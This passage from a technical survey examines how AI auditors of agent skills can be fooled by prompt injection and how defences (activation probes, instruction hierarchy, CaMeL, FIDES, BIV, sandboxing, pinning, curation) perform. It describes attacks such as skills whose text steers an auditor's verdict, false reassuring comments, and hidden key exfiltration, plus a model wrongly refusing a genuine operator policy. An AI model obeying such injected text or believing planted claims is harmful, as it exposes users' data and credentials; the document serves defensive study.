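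### Reading the model's internal state

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentTriad*, dispense with the written verdict. Their detector gives a model the user's task and the skill, then reads its internal activations before it generates a word. Trained classifiers produce three probabilities of risk: B from the model's state after reading everything, O from its representation of the skill's operations, and G from how far the purpose, operations and context depart from the relationships normal in harmless skills. The combined score is

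max(B, min(O, G))

and the system blocks the skill at 0.5 or above. If B is 0.3, O is 0.8 and G is 0.6, the score is 0.6 and the system blocks it. G can't block a skill alone, but O needs its support.

Across 5,830 skills and seven models, Yu and colleagues report F1 scores of 99.0% to 99.2%. The scores drop to between 93.0% and 94.6% when each of the five data sources counts equally, so the method works less well on some of the smaller sources. When the open model Mistral-7B judged the skills directly, it detected only about a fifth of the malicious ones. This suggests that a model's activations can contain useful evidence that doesn't appear in its verdict.

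The method requires access to those activations, which companies don't normally provide to customers of their commercial models. It also requires the user's task, which a registry doesn't have when someone uploads a skill, so it fits more naturally in an agent that is about to load the skill. The activations still depend on the text the skill's author wrote, so removing the written verdict doesn't by itself remove the author's influence.

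### Checking whether a verdict survives rewriting

If an auditor changes its verdict when someone rewords a skill without changing what it does, the verdict must have depended partly on the wording. *Structured Security Auditing and Robustness Enhancement for Untrusted Agent Skills* (Lv, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by pairing risky skills with rewritten versions. Its consistency score is the share of pairs in which both versions get the same label ("benign", "suspicious" or "malicious").

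Part of the problem was that models recognised danger but misjudged how serious it was. In one test set, the open model Qwen2.5-14B flagged every risky skill but labelled all the malicious ones "suspicious". Users could still have installed them from a registry that blocks skills labelled malicious but only warns about suspicious ones. The model's accuracy across all three labels was 78.9% when it read the whole package and 64.0% when it read only SKILL.md.

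Their system, SkillGuard-Robust, begins by scoring each file for signs such as hidden instructions or transfers to outside servers. For each sign, it combines the files with the formula

s = 1 − Π(1 − wᵢeᵢ)

where eᵢ is the strength of the evidence in file i and wᵢ is a weight for that type of file. Two files with a weighted score of 0.5 each give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so weak evidence in several places adds up. If the result is uncertain, a language model examines selected excerpts for three patterns: instructions that override the operator's, data transfers disguised as something else, and downloads of outside code. Fixed rules then decide which pattern determines the label.

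Finally, the system compares the original skill with its rewrites. It changes the original's label from "suspicious" to "malicious" if it has confidently labelled all the rewrites "malicious". On 404 skills not used in development, SkillGuard-Robust chose the right label 97.3% of the time, found 98.3% of the malicious skills and scored 98.9% for consistency. On 254 skills from other public sources, the figures were 99.7%, 100% and 100%.

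The last step partly produces the consistency that the researchers then measure. It also needs several versions of the same skill, but a registry normally receives one and would have to generate the rest. The rewrites were fixed in advance, and Lv and colleagues describe harder outside sources as an open challenge.

Consistency also has to be judged alongside accuracy, because an auditor that approves everything is perfectly consistent. Faithful rewrites also preserve false claims, so if a skill contains a false statement that the user's company owns the server receiving its files, an auditor that accepts the statement can approve every version.

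### Training the model to rank and refuse instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. The operator's come first, then the user's, then any in web pages, files and tool results. Training on examples where these levels conflict teaches the model to follow the higher-ranked instruction. With the same prompt, the trained model should now ignore an instruction in a skill to return "safe".

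The hierarchy works only if the model can tell where a line came from, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models often judge the source by the line's style. The hierarchy is also awkward for the user's agent, which has to follow a file from a low-ranked source whenever the user invokes a skill.

SecAlign, from 2025, trains on pairs of responses to the same injected text. One response does what the user asked and the other obeys the injection. The training method, direct preference optimisation, lowers the quantity

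−log σ(β[log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

where a is the good response, b is the bad one, π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the probability before training. σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly each pair counts. The quantity falls when the model makes a more likely relative to b. In Thornton's summary of the SecAlign paper, this brought the success of prompt injections down to about 0% without making the model less useful.

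The pairs rely on a clear division between the user's request and the injected one. When an ordinary agent uses a skill, obeying the file is sometimes the good response and sometimes the bad one. An auditor's developer could write suitable pairs more easily, using a correct verdict as the good response and the verdict the skill's author wants as the bad one.

### Injection rates in recent model cards

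Developers now routinely train their models against injections, and some report the results in system cards, the documents published with a release. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures from OpenAI's August 2026 update, which used an automated attacker called GPT-Red for the direct attacks. Digital Applied (2026) reports a coding test from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, and VentureBeat covers an Anthropic card from February 2026.

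| Model or card | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct, from the user | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Indirect | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Indirect | 2.94% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same | 2.09% |
| Anthropic's February card | One attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
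| Anthropic's February card | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Anthropic's February card | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |

The tests differ too much to rank the companies, but the GPT-5.6 results show that attacks in files, web pages and tool results were far more effective than attacks in text from the user. An auditor is exposed to the more effective kind because it reads a skill as a file or tool result.

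The success rate also depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt in the February test had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost always would. The actual figure after 200 was 78.6%, so some cases apparently resisted all 200 attempts. A rate such as 0.41% is also hard to interpret without its unit. It would be an excellent result if it were the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, but if it were the share of single attempts that succeed, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of producing at least one success.

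According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model on an external benchmark for indirect injection when it came out in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow certain malicious instructions. Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings, and the same applies to low injection success rates.

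These rates mostly measure how often an agent does something the attacker wants, such as leaking data. None of them measures how often attacks succeed against an auditor. Injections inside skills also had much higher success rates against the older models in SKILL-INJECT.

Published defences have a poor record once attackers adapt to them. Wu and Nita-Rotaru note in their review of earlier work that defences that rely on prompts or on a model to detect injections can weaken substantially when researchers optimise attacks against the deployed system. An operator should therefore ask whether the attackers in a test knew about the defence and could revise their text, and how many attempts they had.

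### Resisting orders and believing claims

A false statement in a skill could mislead even a model that never obeyed orders in skills. Suppose a skill uploads every document to an outside address and includes a false comment that the company's gateway removes confidential information first. The operator has asked the model to decide whether the upload is safe, and the comment gives it false information for that decision rather than an order. The model can follow the instruction hierarchy perfectly and still accept the comment as true and approve the skill.

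Ranking the operator above the skill's author settles whose instructions the model should follow, but not whether the author's claims are true, and the operator usually doesn't know whether the gateway exists. There is some evidence that a model can get better at resisting injected instructions and still be relatively weak at judging claims. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's card for those models, reports better resistance to indirect injection, but describes accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1. This weakness is in the model's general behaviour, not its verdicts on skills, so it is only indirect evidence about auditors.

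Training a model to disbelieve every claim would make it reject honest skills, much as Claude Opus 4.5 once mistook a genuine operator policy for an injection. The training examples would need to include true claims, false claims, and claims the model can't confirm or refute from the files. For the gateway comment, the preferred answer would report the upload without judging whether the claim about the gateway is true.

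## Isolation and checks outside the model

Filtering and training lower the chance that a skill's text will deceive an auditor, but no published method rules it out. Operators therefore also have to plan for deception that succeeds.

A wrong approval is the most likely result of an injection, but an attacker may be able to do more. An auditor with a shell and a network connection could run commands or send files to the attacker. If it holds credentials, such as a registry's publishing key, it could reveal them. If it keeps notes or audits several skills in one conversation, text from one skill can influence the verdict on the next. The auditor's written explanation is also a risk, because a person may click a link in it or another model may read it, as ClawHub's final auditor reads the results of other scanners.

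*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once a model has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

### Limiting what the auditor can do

Ordinary software can do every part of an audit that requires access to files, the network or credentials. It can collect the skill's files, look up their hash, send the text to the model and store its answer. The model then needs no tools, network connection or credentials of its own. An operator who also wants to run the skill's code can do so in a separate sandbox that holds nothing valuable.

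Each skill should get a new session with no memory of earlier ones. If one prompt contains ten skills, a malicious skill could include text that gets another skill approved or a competitor's rejected. A skill's files should still share one session, because an attacker can split an instruction between them.

A fixed answer format removes the written explanation as a channel for injection. The software can restrict the model to a label, a finding code from a list, and a file and line number, and then show the reviewer those lines from the original file. This loses some useful detail, so an operator who wants to keep a free-text explanation can display it without working links and never pass it to another model. The software should also approve a skill only after a well-formed "safe" answer, so that an error or a refusal never counts as approval.

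If the model has tools for part of the job, the software has to remove them before the model reads the skill. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a version of this rule for a formal model of agents. The paper compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an injection reveals nothing that the reference agent wouldn't reveal. An agent meets this standard if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, the software has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It also ignores what an attacker could learn from the timing of messages.

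Withdrawing the tools after the auditor has read the skill leaves a gap. If the auditor then loads the publisher's private notes before losing network access, an injection in the skill could send them out. Even if access ends before the notes load, the injection could already have sent anything the auditor remembered from earlier sessions. Dongol also points out that an agent whose every call is blocked passes the test trivially, so the operator has to check separately that the auditor still does its job.

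### Separating control from untrusted text

Some audits need tools after the model has read the skill, for example to check the skill's web addresses against a malware database. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the two-model pattern for this kind of task in 2023. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but it never receives that text. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers as variables and gives the privileged model only the variables' names.

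In the example, the privileged model requests a list of addresses, receives a name for the list, and then requests a lookup of every address in it. An injection in the skill could cause the quarantined model to leave out an address, but it couldn't make the privileged model call a different tool.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, extends this idea. As *ToolFence* (2026) describes it, the privileged model first translates the user's request into a program in a language like Python, and a restricted interpreter runs the program. The interpreter records where each value came from and how the program may use it, so it can make finer distinctions than a sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives an example: if a sandbox permits email, an injection can still send out secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message based on where its contents came from. Willison (2025),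 in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed the design after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

Information-flow control is the general name for tracking data in this way. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. FIDES hides untrusted data in variables, and fixed rules block consequential actions if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to take them.

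#### Security and cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with injections in the data. They counted 152 successful injections against a basic GPT-4o agent and none against FIDES with its rules turned on. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
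|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES had a task completion rate about 8 points higher than a basic agent under the same rules, but about 34 points lower than an agent with no protection. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, narrowed the gap with the unprotected agent.

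CaMeL makes agents slower and increases their token use. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, measured an average of 165 seconds per AgentDojo task on Gemini 2.5 Flash with CaMeL and 11 seconds without it. Input tokens rose about 11-fold and output tokens 28-fold. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), 17 computer-use tasks, with up to five attempts each, cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES.

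CaMeL also works poorly when an agent has to discover the next step as it goes. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested it on 60 open-ended tasks with four models. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed none of the tasks. On GPT-4o, an agent with no defence completed 53% of the tasks and carried out 38% of the attacks. DRIFT, a defence that can revise its plan along the way, completed 30% of the tasks and let through 0.8% of the attacks.

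These losses matter much less for an auditor, because most audits follow the same steps for every skill. A short script that calls a model without tools gives much of the same protection without a planning model. An auditor needs something like CaMeL only if it decides what to do next based on what it finds, like a coding agent that explores a package file by file.

Restrictions on an agent's actions also seem to withstand adaptive attackers better than filters do. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against an automated attacker that revised its injections, knowing only whether each one had worked. PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, let through 28.0% of the revised attacks. Of the five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, only Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls, also withstood the revised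 ones.

### An isolated auditor can still be wrong

These designs limit the actions an injection can cause, but they don't protect the auditor's verdict, because v = M(p, c, t) still depends on the author's text t. Dongol makes the same distinction in analyzing the two-model pattern, where an injection can't add a tool call but can corrupt an answer. An auditor is exposed to that corruption because its only output is an answer.

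Costa and colleagues acknowledge the problem for email summaries, where an injection could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. They suggest a stricter rule that lets an action use only trusted data. An auditor can't work under that rule, because every verdict comes from reading an untrusted skill. Their count of zero successful injections also leaves out attacks that, like an attack on an auditor's verdict, changed only the wording of an output and not the agent's actions.

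The fixed answer format doesn't solve this either. FIDES can let its planning model see a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, because one bit is too small to contain an instruction. But in an audit, that bit is the verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", which is what the attacker wants to change.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues describe a similar limit for software that screens job applications. If a separate model scores each résumé, an injection in one can't discredit the other candidates, but it can still raise that résumé's score. They point out that a candidate could get the same result by sending a particularly good-looking résumé. The stakes are higher for a registry, because one wrong approval can put everyone who installs the skill at risk.

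The operator can reduce this risk by requiring more evidence for a "safe" answer than for an "unsafe" one. Attackers rarely gain anything by getting their own skills flagged, so the software can hold a skill as soon as the model flags it. A "safe" answer should need support from evidence that the skill author's prose can't change.

### Evidence from fixed rules

A fixed rule that ignores comments gives the same result whatever the comments claim. Supplying such results to the model was the most effective defence Thornton tested against false comments.

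The simplest rules limit what a package may contain. In *The sorry state of skill distribution*, the security consultancy Trail of Bits approves of ClawHub allowing only certain file types, which excludes compiled programs and archives. It believes this prevents many attacks without meaningfully limiting what skills can do. Trail of Bits also contributed a strict mode to Cisco's scanner that rejects files the scanner can't examine.

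Rules about behaviour are harder to write, because they depend on what the skill is for. An auditor can instead compare what a skill declares with what it does. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, makes this comparison with a list of 29 capabilities, such as reading sensitive files, running shell commands or sending data over the network. If D is the set of capabilities that a skill declares and A is the set that its code and instructions contain, then

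undeclared = A \ D

unused = D \ A

where A \ D means everything in A that isn't in D. A presentation editor that declares only file access but also runs hidden code has an undeclared capability.

The system, BIV, uses fixed rules to find capabilities in the structured header and the code, and a language model to find them in the prose. The rules can trace a password through a Python program from where the program reads it to where the program sends it. The software rejects any capability the model reports without quoting a matching passage, which removed 5.7% of the model's claims. This check catches capabilities the model invented but not ones it overlooked.

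A mismatch isn't enough to reject a skill. The researchers ran BIV on 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry, and 80.0% had at least one mismatch. He, Li and colleagues reported a much lower figure, 9.4%, because they counted only security-relevant behaviour that fell outside the description. BIV's classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it could label to oversights, such as poor documentation, and 18.9% to malice.

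#### Results on 906 skills

For the detection test, Claude Opus 4.6 read each skill together with BIV's findings and judged whether it was malicious. The researchers compared its results with those of the same model reading the skill alone, and with those of the behavioural rules from Cisco's scanner. The test set had 404 malicious and 502 harmless skills. Only 44 of the malicious ones were real malware, and the researchers generated the other 360 with the published methods of two benchmarks, Skill-Inject and SkillJect.

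| Skills | Rules alone | Model alone | BIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real malware: 44 malicious, 410 harmless | 17 caught, 68 false alarms, F1 0.26 | 14 caught, 2 false alarms, F1 0.47 | 28 caught, 10 false alarms, F1 0.68 |
| Skill-Inject: 160 malicious, 42 harmless | 33 caught, 11 false alarms, F1 0.32 | 138 caught, 1 false alarm, F1 0.92 | 155 caught, 1 false alarm, F1 0.98 |
| SkillJect: 200 malicious, 50 harmless | 90 caught, 12 false alarms, F1 0.60 | 126 caught, no false alarms, F1 0.77 | 192 caught, no false alarms, F1 0.98 |
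| All 906 | 140 caught, 91 false alarms, F1 0.44 | 278 caught, 3 false alarms, F1 0.81 | 375 caught, 11 false alarms, F1 0.95 |

BIV and the model alone disagreed on 109 skills, and BIV was right on 99 of them, so the improvement isn't due to chance. However, the overall F1 of 0.95 mostly reflects the generated attacks. On real malware, BIV caught twice as many skills as the model alone but still missed 16 of 44. With so few samples, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 49% to 76%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 86% of the same 44 skills, and the researchers recommend it where missing a malicious skill is worse than doing an extra review.

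BIV would also raise many false alarms in a real registry. If 0.3% of the skills were malicious and BIV had the same error rates as on the real-malware set, only about 7% of its flags would be correct, compared with 74% in the test.

#### When the model can overrule the rules

BIV flags a skill if the model classifies it as malicious or the fixed risk calculation reaches "high". The model can therefore add a flag but can't remove one that the calculation triggered. In SkillSpector, by contrast, the model can dismiss a rule's finding.

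One real skill presented itself as an ordinary presentation editor and declared only file access, but a single line in a large JavaScript file contained encoded code that gave an outsider remote control of the computer. Opus 4.6 judged the skill safe, even when given BIV's findings. Sonnet 4.5 also judged it safe, and explained the suspicious operations as necessary for editing presentations. BIV still flagged the skill because the rules had found undeclared code execution combined with encoding.

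The model's "safe" verdict is final for any rating below "high". This covers skills with fewer than two indicators of harm when the only evidence is in their written instructions. A prose-only skill with one harmful step can therefore pass if its explanation persuades the model. The exception makes sense because findings from prose are less reliable and blocking on each one would stop many legitimate skills, but it leaves the decision to the model where the skill author's wording has the most influence.

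The skill's author can also influence the risk calculation, since some capabilities raise the risk only if the description omits them. BIV doesn't record where data goes, so it can't distinguish sending a key to the service that issued it from sending it to a thief. *Trust No Skill*, an account of the system by Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, Unit 42, concedes that BIV isn't robust against someone who has read the paper and writes descriptions to confuse the model. Nobody has measured how much such descriptions lower its detection rate.

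### Watching a skill run

A sandbox can record which files a skill opens and which addresses it contacts, and a reassuring comment in the skill can't change that record. Liu, Chen and colleagues relied on such records when counting malicious skills. The BIV researchers used them to find possible labelling errors in their real malware, and removed 12 of the 56 samples they had retrieved after neither a test run nor a reading of the files revealed malicious behaviour.

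Fake credentials make the record easier to interpret. If a recipe finder sends out a fake cloud password planted in another program's folder, the software can block it without using a model. The rule must still let a skill send a service's own key to that service. If a model interprets the record instead, the skill's printed output is another place where an attacker can put text meant to persuade the model.

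A clean run is weaker evidence than a suspicious one. The harmful step may depend on a date, a file or a request that the test doesn't include. Prose instructions also have no effect unless an agent follows them, and agents don't always follow them. If an agent carries out a harmful instruction in 40% of runs, one run has a 60% chance of missing it, and three independent runs have about a 22% chance of all missing it.

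The record also can't settle whether an action was legitimate, for example whether the server that received a document belongs to the user's company.

### Keeping the verdict attached to the files

A verdict protects a user only if the agent loads the same files that the auditor examined. The registry can ensure this by storing each verdict with a hash of the whole package. The installation software checks the hash before installing the skill, and the agent's software can check it again before loading the skill. If the hash no longer matches, the skill has changed and needs a new audit.

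This practice, called pinning, prevents an author from getting a harmless version approved and then replacing it with a harmful one. It also delays legitimate updates, including security fixes, because each needs a new audit, though an automated audit is cheap. The hash doesn't cover anything the skill downloads later, so the software has to block those downloads or pin them too.

### Limiting the skill at run time

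If a recipe finder can't read credentials or contact unknown servers, it can't steal passwords even when the auditor has wrongly approved it. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) recommends giving coding agents only the access they need to files and outside services. BIV's declared capabilities could serve as a starting list of permissions, so a skill would fail if it tried anything it hadn't declared. But 80.0% of skills have mismatches, so many honest ones would stop working until their authors corrected the descriptions.

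Information-flow control is harder to apply to the user's agent than to an auditor. FIDES failed many banking tasks because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file made the agent's context untrusted, so the rules blocked the payment that followed. A skill is also a file of instructions from a stranger. If the software labels it untrusted, the skill can do little of consequence, but if an auditor's approval makes it trusted, the protection depends on the audit being correct. Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets the content determine what the agent does, which is how people often use skills.

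Asking the user to approve risky actions helps most when the approval is specific. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply to an email, but her approval covers any use of the "send" tool. An injection uses that approval to send her private data, and her own reply then fails because the approval is used up. If she approves the exact message and recipient, the injected message can't go out. Frequent requests are also a risk, because tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, as Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues warn.

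Registry reviewers face the same fatigue, so they need a short queue. Based on BIV's findings, the Palo Alto researchers suggest a mandatory security review for the 5.0% of skills that appear to contain a chain of harmful steps, and a lighter one for another 16.8%. The first group has 2,490 skills, which would take one person about 1,250 hours to review at half an hour each. Most are probably harmless, since few skills prove malicious in manual checks. Reviewers should see the code and the sandbox record before the model's explanation, because any text that misled the model may also have shaped its explanation.

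### Curated collections

Trail of Bits argues that organisations shouldn't rely on scanners to decide which unknown developers to trust. Its researchers got malicious skills past Cisco's tool and the scanners used by ClawHub and skills.sh, most with less than an hour's work. They strongly discourage using public registries for agents that handle sensitive work. They recommend that an organisation keep its own collection of reviewed skills, know where each one came from, pin its version, and control who can add or update it. Trail of Bits publishes such a collection, and Anthropic lets organisations manage the plugins available to their staff.

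Honest skills can look malicious. Anthropic's official skills for Microsoft Office files include a script that loads compiled code into another program to get around a restriction in some sandboxes, a technique malware also uses. Cisco's scanner, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the issue "low" after reading the explanation in the skill. The explanation was probably true, but the scanner was relying on the author's word, as it would with a malicious skill. An organisation that already has good reason to trust Anthropic has less need to work out from the files whether the skill is malicious.

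Curation also makes it harder for an adaptive attacker to keep trying. Anyone can test a public scanner repeatedly, but a curator can refuse submissions from strangers and will probably notice when the same person keeps submitting new versions of a rejected skill. The curator can still make mistakes, and an attacker may take over a trusted author's account, which is one reason to pin versions even within the collection.

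The main drawback is coverage, because a company can review a few hundred skills carefully but not everything on ClawHub. People will keep installing skills from public registries, and scanning protects them from much of the crude malware there. Antivirus engines had caught most of the skills that ClawHub rated malicious, and models can catch some of what those engines miss. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe a skill with instructions for agents to send out API keys under the pretext of maintenance. VirusTotal's AI analysis identified the theft, although no antivirus engine had flagged the file in nearly two months. Both work for Google, which sells access to that analysis, but their example is consistent with ClawHub's own data.

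The value of scanning therefore depends on the attacker. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison objects to products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because that is a failing grade in web security. The objection is strong when an attacker targets a particular company and can revise the attack until it works. It matters less for a campaign like ClawHavoc, which published hundreds of similar skills, because a registry that recognises the pattern can remove most of them before many people install them. Trail of Bits itself accepts that better scanners will "help at the margins". A registry can scan everything it hosts, and an organisation with valuable secrets can let its agents install skills only from its own collection.
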